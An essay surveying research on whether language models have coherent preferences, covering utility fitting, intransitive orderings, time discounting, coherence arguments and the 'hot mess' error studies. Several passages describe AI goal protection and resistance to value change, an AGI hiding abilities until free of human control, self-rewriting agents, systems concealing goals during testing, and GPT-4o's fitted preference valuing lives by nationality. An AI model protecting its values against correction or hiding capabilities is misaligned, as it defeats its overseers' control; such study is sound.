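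To turn the percentages into utilities, they used a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome *x* as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The language model picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw, so

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the parrot has a mean of 1, a gift voucher has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the real ones. The researchers then check how well the fitted utilities predict other choices.

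The fit was better for larger language models, which also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did.

Expected utility also requires the value of a gamble to equal the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with explicit gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, and with events whose odds the models had to judge for themselves, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. In both cases, larger models' valuations were closer to this average. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

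Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such preferences when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have developed value systems of their own.

### What noise around one ranking can't produce

A good average fit can hide disagreement within a model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looks for such disagreement in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs, using four wordings, both orders of each pair, and random letters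 as labels.

Suppose a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. If it chooses A over B 65% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 75% of the time.

Any model with one ranking and evenly spread noise meets this requirement:

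1. Each item has a fixed score. At each choice, the model adds random noise to both scores and picks the higher total. The noise follows the same distribution for every item.
2. The chance of choosing one item over another therefore depends only on the gap between their scores, and a larger gap never lowers it.
3. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.
4. Neither of those gaps is negative, so the gap between A and C is at least as large as either.

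Noise can lead such a model to pick C over A once, but there is a limit to how often this can happen in the long run. In a finite sample, some violations of that limit will appear by chance. Chawla and colleagues therefore found the single ranking that best fitted each model's answers, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, and compared the violations in the simulated answers with those in the real ones.

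The real violations were larger than chance would explain in nearly every case. For example, gpt-oss-20b usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained when the researchers looked at each wording and order separately, though its size varied greatly. OLMo 3 7B fell short of the requirement on moral dilemmas by a typical 9 percentage points more than chance would explain, compared with 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

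This result doesn't rule out the kind of model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because theirs lets noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The formula predicts that the language model will choose A over B 92% of the time, B over C 69% of the time and A over C 83% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92% for A over C, so these choices violate it even though the means form one ranking. Uneven noise can't produce a cycle, because the language model would still choose the outcome with the higher mean more than half the time. Uneven noise could therefore explain some of the violations, but not the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

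### Consistent orderings that combine into a cycle

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several internally consistent preference orderings and uses one at random for each answer. For example, a model might rank three jokes in one of three ways each time it answers.

| Ordering, funniest first | How often the model uses it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 35% |
| C, A, B | 25% |

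The model picks A over B 65% of the time, because A comes before B in the first and third orderings. It picks B over C 75% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. Its usual choices therefore form a cycle, even though no single ordering contains one. The Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull noticed the same problem in church elections in the thirteenth century. It also caused the cyclic preferences of the mind whose motives voted on plans.

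Two orderings are enough to violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C 70% of the time and B, C, A the other 30%. It picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C every time, so strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C every time, but it does so only 70% of the time. If each ordering fully determines every choice, however, a cycle in the model's majority choices needs at least three orderings, because with two, the majority choices always follow the more common ordering.

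The statistical model that Chawla and colleagues fitted is less rigid. It first picks ordering *k* with probability π*ₖ*. With probability α*ₖ*, it then ignores the ordering and tosses a coin, which allows for models that say they are choosing at random. Otherwise, it compares the items' scores θ in that ordering. Overall, the chance of choosing *i* over *j* is

the sum, over all *k*, of π*ₖ* × [α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) / (1 + e^(θ*ⱼₖ* − θ*ᵢₖ*))]

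The fit allows up to five orderings, but some may hardly ever be used. Chawla and colleagues therefore report an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of ordering k. This number is 5 if five orderings are equally common and 1 if the model always uses the same one. For human answers to the moral dilemmas, the three orderings had weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so the effective number was about 2.6.

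| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

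*The fitting procedure did not settle reliably.

Eight of the 28 results are 1.00, so having several orderings is common but far from universal. The highest figures are less certain because, in tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. Still, the mixture usually predicted pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did.

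The mixture doesn't explain all the violations either. On moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B has one effective ordering, yet its typical excess of 3.3 percentage points is larger than that of gpt-oss-20b, which has almost four effective orderings. Something else must cause Gemma's violations, perhaps uneven noise or a tendency to weigh different features in different pairs. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons can look like extra orderings, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

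### Whether the orderings are rival motives

The most common ordering in the human answers to the moral dilemmas protected children and pregnant women, and the second most common protected doctors, executives and other high-status people who obeyed the law. These look like rival moral views. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first.

The orderings of cities look more like confusion about their sizes. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third in two orderings, which together account for 41% of its choices, and forty-first in its most common one. Uncertainty about Denver's size isn't a conflict between motives, so we can't infer how many motives a model has from the number of orderings alone.

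Chawla and colleagues call a language model a "parliament of thoughts", but stress that they mean only that it behaves as if it had several preference orderings. The comparison is a little loose, because the fitted mixture has no bargaining or vetoes between orderings. A single ordering determines each answer, and a different one may determine the next.

A trader could exploit a model that switches between preference orderings, even without a cycle in its preferences. Suppose a model that chooses joke A over joke B 65% of the time owns the rights to B, and each swap costs it a cent, which is too little to affect its choices. If it chooses independently each time, the trader needs an average of 1.5 offers to get it to swap B for A and another 2.9 to get it to swap back. After about four or five offers, the model has B again and is two cents poorer. The same strategy works on a model with one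 noisy ranking. Thornley's policy of never accepting anything worse than an option already turned down would prevent this, but the model would need a record of its past trades.

### Coherent about returns, less so about menus

Tests with economic choices have found more consistency. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between two investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. For example, one might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. A score of 1 means that a model met the consistency requirement perfectly.

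| Requirement | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer an investment with both a higher return and a lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rank three investments without a cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Choose equally often between two identical investments | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Keep the same odds between two investments when a worse third one is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Buchanan and Foster also found that preferences changed smoothly as they improved one of the investments in small steps. Most models' choices were fitted well by a simple utility function that values an investment at μ − β*R*, where μ is the expected return, *R* is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of μ, and β measures dislike of risk. In the example above, the second investment has 7 points more return and 419 more units of *R*, so an agent prefers it if β is below 7/419, or about 0.017. The estimates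 for the 12 models ran from 0.003 to 0.011, so all of them were averse to risk, but not enough to reject the second investment.

The two weak scores concern how the researchers presented the choice. When the investments were identical, several models almost always picked the same letter, which loses them nothing. More troubling, a score of 0.122 means that adding a third investment, worse than both of the original two, changed the odds between those two fifteenfold. The model usually still prefers the same investment as before, but the irrelevant option can reverse a close choice. The requirement that the odds stay fixed comes from assuming, beyond the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that each option has a fixed utility and that the random part of the choice takes a particular form.

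These scores are compatible with the violations that Chawla and colleagues found, even though both studies include Gemma 4 31B. Buchanan and Foster's test for cycles and Mazeika and colleagues' count of cycles both use only the direction of each preference, so a model with one ranking and uneven noise could pass both and fail the stricter test. Buchanan and Foster also cancelled out the effect of position before checking for cycles. In addition, a single formula can combine a return and a risk, but no formula that simple ranks an athlete against an old woman.

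Budget tests support the same conclusion. Andrews describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. It averaged over 0.997 on an index where 1 means that the purchases never contradict one another, a better score than people got in similar experiments. But the study used only two goods and few budgets, so contradictions had little chance to appear. In another study that Andrews cites, telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent.

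Asking for numbers is a stricter test of consistency than asking for choices, because a model could rank every hotel consistently and still give prices that are inconsistent with each other. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about what a person would want, such as how much they would pay for something. In examples with flights, apartments and hotels, no single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. The judgements were about someone else's preferences, so they may reflect how well the model understands that person more than what the model itself prefers.

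### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model will work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They fitted seven models' rankings of political policies and of outcomes in which animals or people of different nationalities or religions are saved. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

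The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese for a supposed competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. For each task, each model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better without knowing about the outcomes.

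| First version | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Outcome ranked low | 51.2% |
| Told how important it was to do well | Not told | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class" | Told it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from a preferred outcome, while directly urging the model helped in 25 of them.

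Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. The models weren't already doing their best, since urging them to do better improved their work. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes made no difference, and the models' work was no better even when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when there was no prize. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

However, the models did worse work when the prize would pay for a harmful outcome, so the use of the prize evidently had some effect on them. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse work may be a partial refusal. This result shows that consequences can affect a model's effort, but not that the model's own ranking of outcomes does.

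### Whether a ranking without effort is a goal

*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a LessWrong post about this experiment, argues that our goals and values are defined by the fact that they motivate us. We show that we value one thing over another by putting more effort into getting it, and a model choosing between "A" and "B" has no opportunity to do that.

People don't always pass this test either. A translator might give their own money to one charity over another, but work equally carefully whichever charity receives the fee, because they think every client deserves good work. Something similar may be true of models. Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

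The translator's professionalism would be a better explanation if the models had already been working as hard as they could. But they worked harder when someone told them that the competition was important, and not when lives were at stake. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. If so, they could have treated the original choices between outcomes as fictional too, which would make the rankings less interesting.

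These rankings are dispositions to give certain answers, which is enough for a preference as Bales defines it. They aren't goals, at least not yet, because the models don't reliably act on them. The models seem to rank outcomes without wanting them, unlike an addict, who may want a drug without liking it. This makes a well-fitting utility function weaker evidence that a machine will gather resources or resist shutdown.

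The rankings can still do harm. If a hospital or a charity asks a model to decide whom to help, the model's answer determines who gets help, and a bias like GPT-4o's could lead to deaths without any effort by the model. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that seemingly misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern. I think this is true of dangers that depend on a model pursuing an outcome, but not of decisions that people hand over to it. They also note that they didn't test the latest frontier models, and that preferences might affect behaviour in other settings.

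A model's preferences can also differ between kinds of choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences fitted to standard one-off questions with preferences fitted to the same models' moves in strategic games. The models gave more weight to the environment and to a partner's payoff when answering questions than when playing. Each set of preferences could still be coherent, but a function fitted to the answers would predict the moves badly.

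### How patient models are

Mazeika and colleagues also measured time preferences by offering models either $1,000 immediately or a different sum after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that the model valued as highly as the immediate $1,000. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. However, the main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

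If the hyperbolic curve is real, it could cause more trouble for a model than for a person. A model with fixed weights, no memory and no access to the date will tend to answer the same question the same way this month and next, so unlike many people it satisfies what Callender calls invariance almost automatically. A hyperbolic curve would then imply that its choices change as the dates approach. None of these researchers tested this by asking again as the dates approached.

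Other experiments cast doubt on whether models have a stable discount curve. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) first used a standard set of 27 questions about choosing between money now and money later. In the hyperbolic formula *A*/(1 + *kD*), which gives the present value of an amount *A* delayed by *D* days, the impatience *k* was at most 0.0025 for the models and 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth at least $93 today to the models and $72 to people.

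The researchers then varied the delayed sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where a model would switch from one to the other. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, half of the switching points implied a *k* above 0.018, which indicates less patience than people show. When it wrote out its reasoning first, only 10 questions produced a switching point, compared with 26 when it didn't. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. When told to play a heroin patient, it once wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later". As in answer thrashing, the answer contradicted the reasoning, but here the model didn't mention the contradiction.

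Larger models did better when a choice between payments had a correct answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, sometimes with a deadline by which the money had to be useful. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and two others always chose it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger sum about half the time, because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. With no deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Claude Opus 4.7 each kept its choice in 92% of pairs when the options swapped places. Stability under reordering is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about time. Choosing the only payment that will arrive in time shows that a model understands deadlines, but it doesn't show how much the model values the future.

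In the same experiment, describing the decision differently also changed some models' preference for the later sum by more than 20 percentage points. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the instructions encouraged them to think about the future. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests a more basic requirement, that a model should become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grows. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't meet it. It may therefore be too early to call models present-biased or patient, because a discount curve fitted to one set of questions may not describe their answers to another.

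### Whether a model would keep its ranking

The fitted utilities are one way to test whether a model would change itself. Mazeika and colleagues added outcomes in which the model's future preference between two things had reversed, and asked the models to compare these with other outcomes. Larger models rated such reversals lower, especially when they would overturn a strong preference. These answers are consistent with Omohundro's prediction that capable systems would protect their utility functions.

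But in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, answers to the same kind of question failed to predict effort. Mazeika and colleagues also say that their result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. A better test would be to give a model a task whose result will be used to retrain it, and check whether it performs worse when the retraining would reverse one of its strong preferences. For a model with several preference orderings, the outcome might also depend on which ordering it used during the test.

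## Whether greater capability removes conflicting drives

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models have more consistent preferences, so conflicting drives might fade as AI systems improve. Advocates of coherence arguments expect something like this, because a more capable agent should be better at noticing what it loses through its conflicts. But it should also be better at working around those conflicts without removing them, as a smoker does by leaving their wallet at home so they can't buy cigarettes.

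### Grace's reply to Shah

Shah argued that coherence alone doesn't imply goal-directedness, since any behaviour fits some utility function. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, replied that this argument is about what is logically possible, whereas forecasting requires judging what is likely. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it may make some behaviours more common, because an internally incoherent agent has a reason to change.

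Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. The program upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence of choices first. But suppose the program wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these two goals differently in each comparison. Then it has wasted $1 a week by its own standards, which gives it a reason to settle on one set of weights.

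She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Only the second couple is likely to drive off, once they settle their argument.

Grace expects a repaired agent to resemble the old one, with less conflict. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. It probably won't come to value some elaborate sequence of trades. Because it will waste less, it will be better at pursuing what it already wanted, and in that sense more goal-directed. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years.

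A companion page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists what must be true before pressure toward coherence changes an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely losses must be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must also be able to change its preferences and must treat the loss as a reason to do so. An agent with cyclic preferences might conclude that losing money is good, because it approved of every trade that led to the loss.

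### Whether there is anything to repair

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Grace's reply needs an account of preferences that doesn't rest on behaviour, and that she doesn't give one. If we can only infer preferences from what an agent does, Shah's construction applies again. Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a video game. An engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers, even though someone could prove theorems about health points and real people do die if they take too much damage.

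A reply to Ngo pointed out that a points system for deciding which patients doctors should treat first would still be valuable. A utility function could likewise be useful for comparing an agent's options while revealing little about the mechanism that chooses between them. Conflicting drives are part of that mechanism, so Ngo's objection is serious here. It is weaker where researchers can measure something besides the choice, as Anthropic did when it found the feature that pushed a model towards writing "48".

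Shah accepts that an agent which already cares about ordinary outcomes has reason to become coherent. He objects to the earlier step from being intelligent to caring about outcomes at all. His view therefore ended up fairly close to Grace's. Both agree that a system with weak goals is under some pressure to develop strong ones, and that this pressure may disappear in a system with no goals. The language models that ranked outcomes but didn't work harder for the ones they preferred may be close to having no goals.

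*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a forum post by DragonGod, makes a more radical objection. Strong coherence here means acting, at least approximately, as an expected-utility maximizer. DragonGod argues that no animal does this, that deep learning is unlikely to produce it, and that it may be an unnatural form for intelligence to take. On this view, values are influences that past rewards have strengthened, and they affect decisions in particular contexts. An agent made of such values could keep them from interfering with each other without merging them into one utility function. A commenter adds that the agent wouldn't want to merge them, because the merged agent would act against some of what it now values.

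Declining the pill doesn't settle whether future agents will be maximizers. Another commenter replied that agents with loosely connected values could still build maximizers, and that people are already trying to design new kinds of AI. The builders would then still have conflicting drives, but the maximizers they built would not.

### Losses that occur in training

Grace distinguishes pressure on the agent itself from pressure on the processes that create it, such as training, and from the advantage that coherent agents may have over rivals. Each of these can leave some conflicts between drives unresolved.

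Training changes a system so that it scores better on the tasks it is trained on. It therefore selects against conflicts that lower the score, not against inconsistency itself. For example, a program trained to reach a goal quickly will lose the habit of walking in circles.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe an agent whose inconsistency is disastrous in one environment and harmless in most others. The agent counts only the rewards at the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward once, and the reward is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on.

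- At the first step it prefers to wait, because 2/3 is more than 1/2.
- At the second step it could take the 2/3, but 3/4 is now within view, so it waits again.
- The same comparison recurs at every later step, so it waits forever and gets nothing.

Collecting at any step would have been better, so the agent's strategy is dominated even without a trader to exploit it. Yet Lattimore and Hutter note that many game-playing programs have the same kind of shifting horizon, because they look a fixed number of moves ahead, and this rarely seems to hurt their play. Most games presumably don't offer a prize that keeps growing while the player waits. A developer who trained the agent only on those games would see no loss, so training would not correct the problem.

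Training on short tasks can leave inconsistency in place too. If every training episode lasts an hour, a system never has to carry out this week's plan next week, so present bias over weeks doesn't lower its score. Training is also unlikely to remove rare conflicts. Even if Claude Mythos Preview had lost its entire score on the one in 10,000 training transcripts with answer thrashing, eliminating thrashing would have raised the average score by only about 0.01%. When the answer key was wrong, as in the triangle problem, training rewarded the side of the conflict that favored the wrong answer.

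Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on how much an agent can lose, by its original standard, when the way it weighs future rewards changes over time. The limit depends on how much the weights differ from one moment to the next, so small inconsistencies cause small losses. The pressure to avoid these losses by becoming more coherent should therefore weaken as an agent approaches coherence, and may stop mattering before the agent gets there.

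### Competition between systems

Competition selects against systems that lose more money, computing power or customers in total than their rivals do, so a conflicted system can win if it is good enough at everything else. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's rule of thumb that the capability an agent brings to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. By this rule, a system with a capability of 10 that uses 60% of it coherently will beat a perfectly coherent system with a capability of 5.

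The pressure is also strongest on resources that every competitor needs. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. At 5% a year, it can turn $100 today into $105 next year, or the reverse, so it has no reason to value the two sums differently. Its decisions about money will look consistent even if it keeps changing its mind about how to spend it. Rivals would punish a mistake about the interest rate but wouldn't necessarily punish the change of mind, as in the case of Beth, whom competitive markets protected.

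### A present-biased agent that can rewrite itself

A system that can edit its own preferences can change them before they cause losses. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an artificial general intelligence that values a reward *t* days away at 1/(1 + *t*) of its immediate value. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 units of reward that day and 30 units on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it wants to wait for the 30. On Tuesday it will value them at 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it will take the 16.

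If the agent can rewrite itself on Monday, it can change its discount rule to 1/(1 + *t* + *m*), where *m* is the number of days since the rewrite. On Tuesday, *m* is 1 and the two rewards are still worth 8 and 10, so the agent waits, as it planned on Monday. This agrees with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if each day's weights are the first day's weights multiplied by some constant.

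As with the present-biased planner, the rewrite binds only later selves. If the agent can't rewrite itself until Tuesday, it will take the 16. The rewrite also makes the agent far more patient as time passes. Before the rewrite, the agent would always demand more than 32 units tomorrow in exchange for 16 today. Ninety-nine days afterward, the weights on today and tomorrow are 1/100 and 1/101, so it would accept anything above 16.16. Someone who tested the agent before the rewrite and found it too impatient for long projects would be badly wrong about it three months later.

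Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AGI might not change its preferences. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or it may dislike making them. It may hide the ability until it is free of human control. It may also prefer to bind its later self in another way, such as by making that self less intelligent or less well informed so that it defers to the old plan. Relativity could also interfere, because a rule that depends on elapsed time gives a later self a reason to travel near a black hole, where less time would pass for it.

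The agent that waited forever can also avoid its loss through foresight. Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent's later selves as players in a game, each of whom controls one step. If the second-step self expects the third-step self to wait, it has nothing to gain by waiting, so it collects the 2/3. The first-step self foresees this and is content to leave the reward until then. The agent no longer loses the reward, but its preferences still shift at every step. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that agents who play such games can behave in ways that no single set of weights would produce.

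### Which drive does the rewriting

Omohundro predicted that capable systems would protect their utility functions. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when they would. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score. Whether the program does this depends on how it evaluates the future.

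- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. It makes the replacement and stops caring about chess.
- An ignorant agent doesn't foresee that the change will affect its later moves. It is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent foresees the effects and judges them by its current utility function. It sees that it would win fewer games, and refuses.

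Only the realistic agent reliably protects its goals. The hedonistic agent would also resolve any conflict between its drives, but by changing the drives so that they no longer favor different outcomes.

The proof assumes that the agent starts with one utility function and discounts exponentially. An agent with conflicting drives that judges the future by its current utility function is judging it by whichever drive is in control. Suppose an AI runs a company's servers, and control of the AI alternates daily between a drive to save energy and a drive to keep the servers fast. Each day the AI can work on either energy or speed. The energy drive values a day of energy work at 10 and a day of speed work at 3. The speed drive values them at 2 and 9.

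| Next 100 days | Value to the energy drive | Value to the speed drive |
|---|---|---|
| Control keeps alternating | 650 | 550 |
| Energy drive takes over for good | 1,000 | 200 |
| Speed drive takes over for good | 300 | 900 |

Whichever drive is in control, the AI would give up as much as 350 units to make that control permanent. So if it gains the ability to rewrite itself on an energy day, it will become an energy saver. If it gained that ability a day later, it would become the opposite. The coherence argument correctly implies that the AI will end up with one utility function, but not which one.

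No other division of the days would satisfy both drives better, either, because each extra day of energy work is 7 units better by the energy drive's measure and 7 units worse by the speed drive's. If either drive could block a rewrite, the AI might keep alternating indefinitely. With the patient and impatient motives, by contrast, a lasting compromise could satisfy both better.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

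These arguments assume that more capable systems will notice their conflicting drives and try to remove them. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that intelligence makes behaviour more coherent. He asked separate groups of people to rank animals, humans, organizations and AI models, some by intelligence and others by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. But people may have been judging something other than coherence. According to a comment on the essay, intelligent things act in a wider range of environments, so their behaviour varies more, and observers mistake the variety for incoherence.

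Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave AI models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. A simple version of the calculation measures each answer's error as its squared distance from the correct answer.

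| How often the model gives each answer | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| A 60%, B 20%, C 20% | 0.24 | 0.56 | 70% |
| A 95%, B 5% | 0.005 | 0.095 | 95% |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They fixed real software bugs and answered questions about science, general knowledge, and safety, such as whether they wanted to survive.

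The clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher on every kind of task when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were much less consistent. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent, since a model that gets lost may reason for longer as a result.

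On the easiest general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest, their errors were no more consistent, or slightly less so, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias (systematic error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error).

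Instructing models to reason for longer made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped much more, because it divides the variance by the number of answers. In the table's second row, averaging eight answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and the error-incoherence from 60% to 16%. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't repeat an irreversible step and average the results.

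### Variance and the absence of a goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics dispute this conclusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, forum writer RobertM points out that a model could make almost no errors and still score as highly incoherent, like the model in the table's last row. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent. When there is only one tempting wrong answer, this version of the incoherence score equals the model's accuracy on the question.

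Variation can also serve a goal. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably on purpose, and a commenter on RobertM's post made the same point about optimal play in games generally. A model can also be in conflict without varying its answers. If the model that derived 24 for the triangle's area wrote 48 every time, its error would be entirely bias and its error-incoherence would be zero.

One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had measured only whether errors agree across separate attempts. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines variance from different mechanisms, which need different remedies. *Another short critique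 of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that sorting questions by reasoning length does not settle whether the main conclusion is true.

The measure still provides some evidence about goals. David Johnston, defending the research in the discussion of RobertM's post, argued that a highly capable system with a wrong goal should miss in the same direction each time. A system that adopted a new goal at random every day would keep undoing its own work, so it wouldn't be very capable. Scattered errors are therefore some evidence that a system isn't competently pursuing a wrong goal. RobertM replied that a system hiding its goal would also look friendly and erratic while researchers were measuring it. The tests with known right answers gave the models little reason to pursue anything else, so those results are better evidence about reliability than about motives.

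### Newer models

The models in that research date from the summer of 2025, and AI has advanced a lot since. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested a related kind of consistency by asking seven frontier models for probabilities that should fit together. For example, if a model puts the chance of a storm at 30%, and the chance of a late flight at 80% with a storm and 20% without one, it should put the overall chance of a late flight at 38% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2).

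The two most coherent models reasoned the least, using about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. But the seven models differed in many other ways, and within each model, harder questions could have caused both longer reasoning and larger inconsistencies. The figure calculated from a model's separate judgements was closer to the truth than its direct answer only 39 to 49% of the time, so a model that made itself consistent by always adopting the calculated figure would have made its answer worse more often than better.

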